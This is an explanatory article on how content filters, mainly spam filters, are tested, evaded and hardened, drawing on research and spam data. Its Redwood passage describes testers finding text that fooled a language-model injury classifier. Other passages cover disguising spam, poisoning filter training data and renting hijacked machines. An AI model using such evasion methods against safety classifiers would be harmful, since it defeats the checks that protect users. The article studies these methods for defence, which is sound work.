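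Minutes per evasion is a useful unit because an operator can compare it with what a sender stands to gain. Doubling the time might deter someone who needs a new disguise for every message, but 26 minutes won't deter a spammer who can send the same message to a million people.

The high false positive rate did little harm in this case. When the filter blocked a harmless sentence, the language model wrote another, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones. An email service can't replace a blocked message this way, so it couldn't block a quarter of its legitimate mail.

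The time it takes to find an evasion also depends on the testers. In an early trial, one tester found an evasion every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, so the tool made that tester about ten times as fast. Ziegler and colleagues report that in the larger trial it made testers only about 1.6 times as fast. Those testers also tended to write borderline cases, such as a remark implying that a relative had died some time ago. The researchers used the same tool with different tactics and found cases with much clearer injuries.

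In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) later said that Redwood had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave the passage a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the testers' attacks, rather than getting better at recognising injuries.

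He also thought that Redwood should have retrained more often. Many testers found a simple trick and reused it, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. With frequent updates, each trick would have stopped working sooner and the testers would have had to find others. This is a good reason to repeat the test after every change, using new attacks as well as old ones.

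### Estimating what a live filter misses

An adaptive test shows what determined senders could do. The amount of bad content currently getting through also depends on how many senders have found a way past the filter. The filter's operators can't measure that amount from its records alone. They can check the messages it blocked, but the ones it missed are unlabeled among the delivered messages, all of which it scored as acceptable.

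The operator therefore has to draw a random sample of delivered messages and have people label it. If the filter delivered $D$ messages, a share $q$ of the sample is bad, and the filter correctly blocked $C$ bad messages (which takes a second sample, from the blocked pile), the estimated catch rate is

$$\hat r=\frac{C}{C+qD}$$

In the opening example, after the senders adapted, the filter delivered 9,310 messages, 400 of them bad, and correctly blocked 600. A sample of 1,000 delivered messages would contain about 43 bad ones, whereas a sample of that size would have contained five or six before the senders adapted. Chance alone could move the estimated share of bad messages between about 3.0% and 5.6%, which puts the catch rate between 54% and 68%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is more than enough to show that the rate is no longer 95%.

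Sampling requires many labels when misses are rare. If people label $n$ random delivered messages and find nothing bad, they can be 95% confident only that the true share of bad messages is below about $3/n$. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 is bad, they would have to label about 30,000 and find none.

When a filter misses very little, mistakes by the labellers matter as much as mistakes by the filter. Redwood ran into this problem when it tested its classifiers on 100,033 story snippets, each labelled by at least two people. Each classifier missed two or three snippets labelled as injuries. For the original classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 3 in 100,000 filtered continuations still contained an injury, with a range from 0 to 7, and warned that even this range was probably too narrow. The classifiers accepted over 70,000 harmless snippets, so if labellers had wrongly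 marked one in 10,000 of those as an injury, they would have created about seven false misses. When the researchers read the four snippets that at least one classifier had missed, they considered only one a clear injury.

An operator could save work by labelling more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, where mistakes are likely, and fewer of the rest. The operator can correct for this uneven sampling by giving more weight to messages from the thinly sampled group, so Ziegler and colleagues seem too pessimistic in doubting that any method besides plain random sampling is unbiased. But senders disguise their messages to get low scores, which can put them in the thinly sampled group. If the operator labels 500 out of 95,000 low-scoring messages, each one stands for 190, so finding one more or one fewer disguised advertisement changes the estimated total by 190.

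Even a large random sample will probably give too low a figure, because the people who label it see each message without its context. Someone who has never seen "corn" used as a code word will mark the post as harmless. Operators can reduce this error by employing labellers who know the communities. The bad messages these labellers find are also a better starting collection for the next adaptive test than user reports, because a random sample includes messages that recipients were happy to get and so were unlikely to report.

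## Strengthening the filter: cleaning text, retraining, randomness, secrecy and signals about the sender

An adaptive test shows an operator which disguises get through. If most of them are odd spellings, the obvious first step is to restore the normal spelling before the text reaches the classifier.

### Cleaning the text

Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, built a cleaning step for a classifier that detects "engagement bait", Facebook posts that beg for likes or comments. They listed ten ways of disguising such posts, taken from earlier research and public posts. Two simple rules undo five of them.

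The first rule removes characters that a sender has put between letters. It joins single letters separated by spaces, so "l i k e" becomes "like", and deletes a symbol that alternates with letters, as in "l.i.k.e". The second rule replaces look-alike characters with plain ones, using a public table of Unicode look-alikes and a custom list of 38 combinations, such as "/\\" for "A".

The other five disguises are swapped letters, neighbouring keys, missing or repeated vowels, stray punctuation and random spaces. These are harder to reverse because a misspelling can have several possible originals. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary words one character away from "like", including "lime" and "bike". They therefore left the misspellings uncorrected and described each word by how closely its spelling resembles that of a few hundred reference words. They trained a small network to combine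 this description with the contexts in which the word appears. A small misspelling barely changes the description, so the classifier should treat the misspelled word much like the original.

For the test, they disguised every word longer than two characters, using one of the ten methods, chosen at random for each word. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random bait post above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. FastText represents words by the runs of characters they contain.

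| Classifier | Plain posts | Disguised posts | Plain posts, cleaned | Disguised posts, cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| FastText, half its training posts disguised | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| The researchers' own word descriptions | | | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The two rules recovered about three quarters of what FastText had lost and did not worsen its results on plain posts. Training on disguised posts helped very little, although it had worked well for Gröndahl and colleagues. They trained and tested each classifier on one kind of change at a time, which is probably easier to learn than ten kinds mixed together.

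The researchers' method lost the least performance when posts were disguised, but FastText with the same two cleaning rules did better on both plain and disguised posts. The abstract compares the researchers' method after cleaning with FastText before cleaning, which makes the method look better than it is. An operator could get most of the benefit from the cleaning rules alone.

The disguises in this test were artificial and random, and half were of kinds the rules were designed to undo. A real sender would keep whichever disguises still worked. For example, the first rule would probably turn "l i k e a n d s h a r e" into "likeandshare", which isn't a word either. Senders can also use code words or pictures instead of misspellings, which leaves the rules nothing to clean.

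Cleaning does little harm to honest senders' messages if the operator applies it carefully. The posts in the test were in English. Replacing every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a" would ruin a message in Russian, so the operator should make that replacement only in words that mix alphabets. The custom list also turns "()" into "o", which would garble a post about programming.

Cleaning also removes the evidence that someone disguised the text, which is why Hummel and colleagues' model missed a message it had caught before cleaning. An operator could count the corrections and give the count to the classifier. But this would penalise everyone who disguises harmless posts, and Bhalerao and colleagues warn that some people do so to escape surveillance in repressive regimes.

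### Retraining on recent messages

Cleaning rules cover only the tricks somebody has thought of. Retraining can pick up new ones, as long as people keep labelling examples.

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. This worked for a while because spam hardly changed, and words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add. By 2007, Microsoft's email service Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and it could train a new filter in about an hour.

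Spammers reacted to these updates quickly. In 2003, about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised ordinary letters as numeric HTML codes. Honest senders rarely do that, so it was easy to detect, and by 2004 the trick had disappeared. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with HTML comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%, because some versions of that trick were hard to detect. Some new defences did well when tested on years of old mail but lost their effect within a week of going live.

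Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. But when researchers tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to how well the filters did. This suggests that spammers may have been rotating their tricks more than improving them.

Dalvi and colleagues found an extreme case of such rotation when they simulated a filter and a sender taking turns. The sender added whichever words looked most legitimate. The filter then learned from that round's mail, where those words appeared in spam, so the sender dropped them. In the next round they appeared only in legitimate mail again, and the filter went back to treating them as a good sign. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Keeping older spam in the training set would presumably reduce the swings.

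Retraining also lets senders influence the filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, report that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker can do this by sending spam full of ordinary words, which recipients then correctly label as spam.

Suppose a naive Bayes filter learns from 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and "invoice" appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. The word is ten times as common in legitimate mail, so it subtracts 2.3 from a message's spam score. If an attacker sent 100 of the other spam messages and put "invoice" in each, the word appears in 105 spam messages and adds 0.7 instead. The attacker can do this to thousands of words at once, and the filter then starts filtering out legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues also describe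 a targeted version that stops a victim from receiving particular messages, which a dishonest business might use to block a competitor's bid.

An operator therefore needs some protection against bad training data. Prakash and O'Donnell, in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*, describe one approach, used by their company Cloudmark. When recipients report a message as spam or legitimate, the system stores a short fingerprint of the message. It acts on a report only when several recipients with a record of reliable reports agree. The first few recipients of a spam campaign can then protect everyone else without anyone retraining a classifier.

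Since spammers vary each copy, fingerprints have to tolerate small differences. But the more versions a fingerprint matches, the more likely it is to also match legitimate mail. Cloudmark used six kinds of fingerprint and dropped any fingerprint that recipients reported both as spam and as legitimate.

### Planning for the sender's reply

An operator who retrains the filter is always reacting to the sender's last change. Dalvi and colleagues tried to predict the next change and train the filter for it in advance.

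In their model, the sender gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and pays for each change. He looks for the cheapest change that gets a message past the current filter, and makes it if it costs less than he would gain. Let $A(x)$ be the version he sends when the original message is $x$. The new filter then replaces the old probability of seeing a message $x'$ among spam with

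$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

The filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the sender would turn into $x'$, including $x'$ itself if he would leave it unchanged.

In this made-up example, an operator has 1,000 old messages of each kind and considers only those that contain the word "offer". The sender gains more than he loses by adding "minutes" to a message.

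| Message contains | Old spam | Legitimate mail | Ordinary filter | Spam after the sender's reply | New filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "offer" without "minutes" | 900 | 20 | Blocks | 0 | Delivers |
| "offer" and "minutes" | 10 | 40 | Delivers | 910 | Blocks |

The sender adds "minutes" to the 900 messages that the ordinary filter would block. To counter this, the new filter blocks messages with both words. It delivers messages with "offer" alone, because a spammer who knew the old filter would never send one. A careless spammer who sends a plain advertisement would get through. An operator could prevent this by also blocking whatever the old filter blocked, but would then lose the 20 legitimate messages with "offer" alone as well as the 40 with both words.

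In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, planning ahead worked very well. After the simulated sender added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages, while the new filter missed 93, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before any changes. When the sender used synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new filter missed 164. The new filter wrongly blocked no legitimate messages in the first case and one in the second. It probably did better than the filter in the example because hardly any legitimate message contains the exact set of words that the sender would add.

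However, the new filter used information about what the sender could change and what he lost by each change. The sender was responding to the old filter and didn't expect the new one. A sender who studies the new filter could choose a different disguise.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, drop the assumption that the sender is unaware of the new filter. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before choosing a reply. Here the operator picks the filter's weights $w$, and the sender then changes the messages into a new collection $\dot D$. If $C_o$ and $C_s$ are the costs to the operator and the sender, the operator solves

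$$\min_w\ \max_{\dot D\in R(w)} C_o(w,\dot D),\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{\dot D} C_s(w,\dot D)$$

$R(w)$ is the set of the sender's best replies to the filter. If there are several, the operator prepares for the one that does the most damage. The operator's loss depends on the filter's errors on the changed messages and includes a penalty for large weights. The sender's loss depends on the verdicts and includes a penalty for moving far from the original messages.

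Brückner and Scheffer prove that, under some conditions, the sender's best reply shifts each message in direct proportion to the filter's weights, so he changes a feature most where the filter relies on it most. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose the sender wants to minimise a message's spam score plus $\rho/2$ times the squared size of the change. He then lowers each feature by $w_i/\rho$, and the score falls by

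$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i w_i^2$$

Suppose a message has three suspicious features, each with a value of 1. One filter gives the first feature a weight of 3 and ignores the others, while another gives each feature a weight of 1. Both give the message a score of 3. With $\rho=3$, the sender can lower the first filter's score by $9/3$, to 0, but can lower the second filter's score by only $3/3$, to 2. A filter that spreads its weight over many features is therefore harder to game, which agrees with what Lowd and Meek found when they made the weights of their maximum entropy filter smaller.

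The proof assumes that senders can change features by any amount, although a word is either in a message or not. Finding the best filter is also hard in general, and the practical method may find only a locally best one. But the model has the advantage of not treating the sender as a pure enemy. A fraudster wants to make money, which isn't the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, so designing a filter for the worst imaginable sender may be needlessly pessimistic.

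### Randomness and coverage

Both models assume a sender who calculates the best reply. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) observed people searching for one. They recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and the participants completed 482 tasks. In each task, a participant got a spam or phishing email and had 20 tries to edit it so that it passed a naive Bayes filter while staying close to the original. After each try, the participant saw whether the filter had blocked the message and, if not, a score for closeness. Pay ranged from one to five dollars, depending on the best score.

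In some tasks, the researchers reversed the filter's verdict at random 10% of the time. Participants' average score fell from 26.87 to 20.29, and the share of submissions blocked rose from 77% to 82%.

The effect was larger than that five-point rise. Most verdicts were to block, so reversing some at random should have let more submissions through. If participants had written equally good disguises in both conditions, the share blocked would have fallen to about 72%. For it to reach 82%, the filter must have classified about 90% of submissions as spam before the random reversals. The participants who got unreliable verdicts were therefore much worse at finding disguises.

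After a false verdict, the odds that the filter blocked the next submission were more than 20 times as high, and each earlier false verdict multiplied the odds by about 1.5. Since the filter blocked most submissions, most false verdicts must have let a bad disguise through. Participants may then have kept building on a disguise that had never worked. They also spent less time on a submission after several in a row had been blocked, and more after their score improved.

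But the participants were Mechanical Turk workers, not spammers, and they had only 20 tries. A sender with software can submit each message three times and take the majority verdict, which reduces the chance of being misled from 10% to 2.8%, or five times, which reduces it to under 1%. So random verdicts might multiply the number of test messages a determined sender needs by three to five, which would matter much less to him than to the participants.

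Randomness also harms honest senders far more than the other measures described so far. If the operator in the opening example had reversed 10% of the verdicts before senders adapted, the filter would have blocked 972 good messages instead of 90 and delivered 140 bad ones instead of 50. No email service could accept that. Ke and colleagues recommend only a small amount of noise and say operators must weigh it against the loss of accuracy.

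An operator could limit the damage by randomising only the verdicts on messages close to the threshold, where the classifier is least certain. A sender looking for good words, as in Lowd and Meek's attack, would still get unreliable answers, because he works with messages that the filter only just classifies as spam. Ke and colleagues didn't test this version.

Ke and colleagues also found that an email was harder to disguise when the filter used a larger share of its words as features. In their statistical model, raising that share by ten percentage points roughly doubled the odds that a submission would be blocked. They warn that evasion may become easier when developers drop features that add little accuracy, as developers often do. This evidence is limited, because there were only ten emails, and those with better coverage may have been harder to disguise for other reasons. But it agrees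 with the three-feature example, and using more features needn't harm honest senders if the filter has enough training data to avoid learning accidental patterns.

### What to keep secret

An operator can also slow senders down by giving them less information. A filter that silently drops a message gives the sender no feedback, whereas Roblox's hash marks prompted players to try again.

A large email service will find it hard to hide its filter's decisions from senders, because anyone can open an account there. Spammers sent test messages to their own Hotmail accounts until they knew how to beat the filter, and some kept checking those accounts during a campaign. On a social network, a sender can likewise use a second account to check whether a post is visible.

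Honest senders have no reason to run such tests. If the filter wrongly drops a job application, the applicant doesn't know to follow up by phone. She also can't complain, so the operator learns less about the filter's mistakes. Some senders may also disguise harmless words to be safe, as creators on TikTok did.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification*, by Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, studies whether revealing part of a rule can be better than revealing all of it. In their model, people don't know the rule but consider some rules more likely than others. The operator may narrow down the possibilities, but only by saying true things. People then decide whether to change their features, weighing the effort against the chance of being accepted.

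In one example, applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only those with at least 1.9 are qualified. Each applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses an amount equal to any increase in their score. If the operator announces a cut-off of 2, everyone above 1 benefits from raising their score to 2. The operator then accepts all the unqualified applicants who originally scored between 1 and 1.9, and only 55% of its decisions are correct. No other announced cut-off does better.

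Now suppose the cut-off is still 2, but applicants believe there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Someone at 1.85 expects to pass with 90% probability. Moving up to 2 would cost her 0.15 and add only 0.10 to her expected gain, so she stays where she is and is rejected. Someone at 1.95 moves up because it costs him only 0.05. People who start below 1.8 raise their scores to 1.8 at most. Everyone who reaches 2 is qualified, and the operator makes no mistakes.

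Silence would have worked equally well here, because the applicants held these beliefs before the operator said anything. The same is true of the paper's other worked example. Cohen and colleagues present both results as benefits of partial disclosure, but they also report a case in which partial disclosure keeps out more unqualified people than either silence or full disclosure.

The paper's general result is more useful to an operator. When senders differ only in a score like this one, no policy wrongly rejects fewer good senders than full disclosure, but silence lets through at most as many bad ones as full disclosure does. (The paper calls an accepted bad sender a "false positive", the reverse of the usage here.) The right amount of secrecy therefore depends on which mistake is worse.

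These results assume that everyone holds the same beliefs, that the operator knows them, and that the rule stays fixed. They also leave out testing by senders. A spammer who can send a thousand trial messages doesn't have to guess where the cut-off is, so the model fits a one-time applicant for an advertising account better than a bulk emailer.

An operator can tell people which rule they broke without revealing a score or naming the suspicious words. A sex educator who learns that the platform allows the word "sex" in lessons can stop writing "seggs", while a spammer learns almost nothing from being told that the platform bans spam.

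The economists Kominers and Shapiro find that secrecy about a moderator's policy can also make recipients distrust the moderator. In their model, blocking messages that enable harmful acts can still help in that case, but blocking messages that encourage false beliefs can backfire.

### Signals about the sender

Rewriting a message doesn't change where it came from or how its sender has behaved. Gilmer and colleagues wanted features that are hard to fake, and these signals are harder to fake than wording.

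To use signals about the sender, the operator first has to know who sent a message, because anyone can type a false address into an email. Prakash and O'Donnell describe two ways to check. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers that send its mail, and the receiving server checks that a message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiving server can check against a key the domain publishes. The filter can then keep a record for each domain and treat a domain with a history of spam more strictly.

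Authentication shows only where a message came from. When an authentication scheme called Sender ID appeared in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and used the scheme to prove that their spam came from those domains. A new domain has no bad history, so the operator has to decide how to treat mail from domains the filter hasn't seen before. A lenient filter lets a spammer use a new domain for every campaign, but a strict one may keep a new business from reaching its first customers.

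Prakash and O'Donnell were also sceptical because these schemes identify the machines that send the mail, which many people may share. They expected reputation to work well for small organisations that control their own mail and for networks set up purely to send spam. A large provider's reputation would fall somewhere in between, since a few infected computers among its customers could damage the reputation of everyone else. Blocking individual internet addresses has the same problem, and an honest sender can also inherit an address that a spammer has used.

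An operator can limit how many messages each account sends without judging any sender. If each account may send only 100 messages a day, the 62,000 test messages in Lowd and Meek's longest attack on naive Bayes would take one account about 620 days, or 620 accounts one day. Most people would never notice such a limit, but a school that writes to all its pupils' parents would need an exemption, which would give attackers a reason to steal its account.

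Spammers get around limits and bad reputations by using other people's machines and accounts. In the mid-2000s, specialists infected home computers and rented them out to spammers, in one case for three dollars a month each. People also trade in stolen accounts and "aged" ones, which were opened long ago and kept out of trouble to look trustworthy. Aged accounts become more valuable as filters give more weight to a clean history.

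Even so, having to buy accounts or rent machines puts a price on each message. If a machine rents for three dollars a month and sends 1,000 messages a day, each message costs the spammer 0.01 cents. If a limit reduces that to 100 a day, each message costs 0.1 cents. A spammer who earns 20 dollars from every 100,000 messages, or 0.02 cents each, makes a profit without the limit and a loss with it. The limit wouldn't stop a fraudster who can take thousands of dollars from a single victim.

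The owner of a stolen account suffers too, because the filter starts to treat their own mail as spam. Prakash and O'Donnell suggest that a filter might learn each sender's normal pattern and detect when infected software takes over. If an account that usually writes to five people a day suddenly writes to 500, the operator can hold the messages and ask the owner to confirm them. A thief can avoid this check by keeping to the owner's usual pace, but would then need 100 stolen accounts to reach 500 people a day.

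## Deciding how strict to be when senders and readers both react

However strong the filter, its operator still has to choose a threshold. If nobody reacts to that choice, simple arithmetic settles it. Suppose a message is bad with probability $p$, a false positive costs $C_{fp}$ and a false negative costs $C_{fn}$. Delivering the message costs $p\,C_{fn}$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$, so the operator should block when

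$$p>\frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

If losing a good message is ten times worse than delivering a bad one, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91. If it is a thousand times worse, the highest ratio Dalvi and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.999. Graham's stricter rules blocked legitimate mail, and anyone who has had that happen will probably choose a high ratio.

The rule uses the true probability that a message is bad, but the operator only has a score. Say 1,000 messages a day score 0.5, and half of them are bad. An operator with a threshold of 0.91 rightly delivers them. Spammers then learn to write messages that score 0.5 and send 9,000 of them a day. Now 95% of the messages with that score are bad, so the operator should block them all, including the 500 good ones.

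Retraining can correct the score for a while. But the rule also treats the number of bad messages and the harm each one does as fixed, and a stricter filter can change both.

### Whether better filters lead to more spam

*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article from the late 2000s in Communications of the ACM, argues that better filters make spammers send more. Spammers compete for recipients' limited attention, and because anyone can start spamming, newcomers keep arriving until the average spammer makes no profit. A better filter blocks everybody's spam, so the few messages that get through reach a less cluttered inbox. Each is then more likely to make a sale, which attracts more spam.

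The article compares spammers to fishing boats. Each boat keeps its own catch, while all of them share the loss from a depleted fishery.

The article gives no formula, but a simple version of the argument shows when it works. Let $c$ be the cost of sending one message, $s$ the share that gets past the filter, and $v(d)$ what a delivered message earns on average when $d$ spam messages reach the inbox. Spammers keep joining until a message only just pays for itself, which means $s\,v(d)=c$. If they send $n$ messages in total, then $d=sn$, and so

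$$n=\frac{d\,v(d)}{c}$$

The number of spam messages sent equals the total revenue from delivered spam divided by the cost of sending a message. A better filter always reduces the number delivered, because each delivered message has to earn more to cover the cost of those blocked. It increases the number sent only if fewer delivered messages earn more in total, which requires an inbox so crowded that an extra message took more revenue from other spammers than it earned.

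In this invented example, sending a message costs 0.001 cents.

| Share of spam blocked | What a delivered message must earn | Delivered per inbox per day | Sent per inbox per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.002 cents | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.01 cents | 15 | 150 |
| 99% | 0.1 cents | 0.8 | 80 |

The first improvement raises the volume of spam by half, and the second cuts it almost in half. Delivered spam falls from 50 messages to 15 after the first improvement, whereas an operator who assumed a fixed volume would have expected it to fall to 10. Recipients with the filter still gain, but network operators have to carry more traffic. If spammers can't tell which inboxes have a filter, someone without one gets 150 spam messages a day instead of 100.

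Spam was growing when the article appeared, and the article cites a December 2006 newspaper headline saying that spam had doubled. Spam's share of email has fallen since 2010. According to Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*, the security company Symantec counted 230 billion spam messages a day in July 2010, or 90% of all email, and the share later fell to 70.5%. Symantec's figure for June 2015 was 49.7%, according to InformationWeek's *Spam Hits 12-Year Low, Symantec Report Finds*. The security company Kaspersky (2026) reports 44.99% for 2025.

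If the volume of spam had stayed the same, legitimate mail would have had to grow elevenfold for spam's share to fall from 90% to 45%. At 90% there are nine spam messages for each legitimate one, and at 45% there are about 0.8.

These companies see different customers' mail, however, and their figures can differ widely. *How reliable is Symantec's sub 50 spam level* (2015) reports that Cisco, which makes network equipment, had put spam's share at a steady 86% or so for 18 months when Symantec reported less than half. Cisco's volume for June 2015 was 5.6 trillion messages, about 16 times the figure attributed to Symantec. The decline was also uneven. Cisco's *Spam hits three year high water mark* reports that spam volume more than doubled by March 2014, to its highest level since late 2010.

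Other things changed besides filters. Scientific American suggests that the decline may have followed the takedown of two botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) mentions that taking down one big spammer in 2009 cut global email traffic by a third. In the formula, a takedown raises $c$, which lowers the amount sent whatever the filter does. The data therefore can't isolate the effect of filtering, but they make it hard to believe that spam simply keeps growing as filters improve.

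The article's advice is sounder than its prediction. It recommends making spam more expensive, for example by filling spammers' address lists with realistic robot accounts. If half the addresses on a list are fake, reaching a real person costs twice as much, and no legitimate message is lost. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and earns spammers and their merchants about $200 million worldwide. With revenue that small, even a modest increase in costs could make much of the trade unprofitable.

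### When readers decide how carefully to check

Readers also react to a filter. They will open messages without thinking if they trust it, and may ignore the whole inbox if they don't. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how this affects the value of a better filter.

In their model, a share $q$ of incoming messages is bad. The filter flags some messages as suspicious, and its operator either blocks those or forwards everything. The reader then decides how closely to examine what arrives, and accepts or ignores each message. The reader gains $b$ by accepting a good message. The loss is $c_1$ if the filter or the reader discards a good message, and $c_2$ if the reader accepts a bad one. Examination carries a penalty of $\lambda$ times the amount by which the reader expects it to reduce their uncertainty.

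What the reader does depends on the bad share of the forwarded messages. Below a level $q_L$, the reader accepts everything without checking. Above a higher level $q_H$, the reader ignores everything. Checking is worthwhile only in between. The two levels are

$$q_H=\frac{e^{b/\lambda}-e^{-c_1/\lambda}}{e^{b/\lambda}-e^{-(c_1+c_2)/\lambda}},\qquad q_L=q_H\,e^{-c_2/\lambda}$$

With $b=c_1=\lambda=1$ and $c_2=2$, they are 12% and 88%. The table uses these values and assumes that 95% of incoming messages are bad and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. The last column is in the same units as $b$ and $c_2$.

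| Catch rate | Bad share of forwarded messages | What the reader does | Gain from catching one more bad message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 94% | Ignores everything | 0 |
| 60% | 88.5% | Ignores everything | 0 |
| 90% | 66% | Checks | 0.29 |
| 99% | 16% | Checks | 1.70 |
| 99.5% | 9% | Accepts everything | 2.00 |

Raising the catch rate from 20% to 60% achieves nothing, because the reader ignores the inbox at both rates. Improvements start to matter at about 61.5%, and from there each additional catch is worth more than the last until the reader stops checking. An operator who tries a somewhat better filter, sees no benefit and stops improving it could therefore be making a mistake.

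The model also shows when the threshold rule is right. A false positive leaves the reader worse off by $b+c_1$, since they miss the gain and also bear the loss, and a false negative leaves them worse off by $c_2$. If readers would accept all mail without a filter, the operator should block flagged messages exactly when the rule is met. If readers would check their mail, blocking must meet a stricter condition than the rule, because they would have caught some of the bad messages themselves. If they would ignore everything, the operator should block whatever the filter flags, even where the rule is not met, because nobody would have read the good messages it blocks.

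So far we have assumed that the operator cares about the reader's effort. Some operators may care only about detection rates, such as those that compete on published benchmarks. Such an operator is tempted to forward suspicious messages and let readers check them. Readers expect this, and when the filter is weak, both the operator and readers are worse off than if the operator could promise to block what it flags. With the same payoffs and 90% of incoming mail bad, the promise is not believable if the filter catches 60% of bad messages and wrongly blocks 20% of good ones, but it is believable if the filter catches 70% with the same false positive rate.

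### When the attacker also chooses how much to send

Ball and colleagues then let an attacker choose how many bad messages to send. He wants as many as possible accepted, and sending costs him nothing. He sends more until the share of forwarded messages that are bad reaches $q_L$, then stops, because beyond that point readers would start checking and he would lose more than he gained. In equilibrium, readers don't check, but the possibility of checking limits the attack.

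Suppose a poor filter catches half of the bad messages but also flags 10% of the good ones. With the payoffs above, the operator does best to forward everything. For every 1,000 good messages, the attacker sends 135 bad ones, and the reader's total payoff is about 730.

A better filter catches 90% of bad messages and flags only 5% of good ones. The operator now finds it worthwhile to use the filter, which blocks 50 good messages. The attacker responds by sending 1,286 bad messages, of which 129 get through. Bad messages still make up 12% of what readers receive, but readers have lost 50 good ones, and their payoff drops to about 640.

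This result depends on two assumptions that fit some attackers better than others. The first is that sending is free. Ball and colleagues say their results hold when sending has a small cost, but an attacker who has to rent machines or buy accounts may not be able to send almost ten times as many messages. The second is that a single attacker controls the total number of messages and so has a reason to protect readers' trust. Thousands of competing spammers have no such reason, because each gains from its own messages while the loss of trust is spread across all of them, just as competing boats overfish a shared stock. A state propaganda agency or one large phishing gang fits the model better than the spam trade does.

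The model supports making messages easier to check. If the effort of checking, $\lambda$, falls from 1 to 0.5, $q_L$ drops from 12% to 1.8%, so the attacker has to hold back more. An operator might make checking somewhat easier by displaying a sender's verified address prominently, which loses no good mail. Ball and colleagues also mention staff training, including the fake phishing emails that some IT departments send to employees.

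They acknowledge that their model is simplified. It assumes that every message is wholly good or wholly bad, that all readers are alike, and that everyone knows the error rates. Real readers probably take months to notice that a filter has improved, and in the meantime they may check more than they need to.

### Strict detectors and honest senders

A strict filter might also make senders more honest. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) study a sender who knows a fact and makes a true or false claim about it. A detector raises an alarm for a share $\beta$ of lies and a share $\alpha$ of true claims. The receiver sees the claim and any alarm, then tries to guess the fact correctly. The sender always wants that guess to be wrong.

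They call a detector aggressive if its true-positive rate is higher than its true-negative rate ($\beta>1-\alpha$), and conservative if it is lower. When the receiver has an equal stake in both facts and is uncertain enough to pay attention to alarms, the share of true claims in equilibrium simplifies to

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\ \text{(aggressive)},\qquad \frac{1-\beta}{(1-\alpha)+(1-\beta)}\ \text{(conservative)}$$

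An aggressive detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 30% of true claims leads to 75% honesty. A conservative one that catches 70% and wrongly flags 10% leads to only 25%, although both detectors have a 60-point gap between the two rates.

Suppose the receiver believes a claim unless the alarm sounds. Against the aggressive detector, a lie misleads the receiver when the detector misses it, which happens 10% of the time. A true claim misleads the receiver when it sets off a false alarm, which happens 30% of the time. So a sender who wants to mislead the receiver tells the truth and hopes it won't be believed.

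This kind of honesty doesn't help the receiver, who knows how often senders lie and takes it into account. In the numerical examples of Pawlick and colleagues, two detectors like the ones above leave the receiver equally well off. The receiver does best with a detector whose two error rates are equal.

The result is also a poor reason to make a spam filter stricter. In the model, every sender wants the receiver to misjudge them, but someone sending a real invoice wants the recipient to recognise it as real, so a false alarm hurts both sender and recipient.

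Pawlick and colleagues also find that a deceiver can gain from a more accurate detector. In their example, a company sets up honeypots, which are decoy computers meant to catch intruders. The company is the deceiver, since it can make a decoy look busy or a real machine look idle, and the intruder has the detector. When only 10% of the machines are decoys, an intruder with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, which does the company great harm, while an intruder with a good detector heeds the alarms and leaves some real machines alone. But when 40% are decoys, the company is better off if the intruder's detector is poor.

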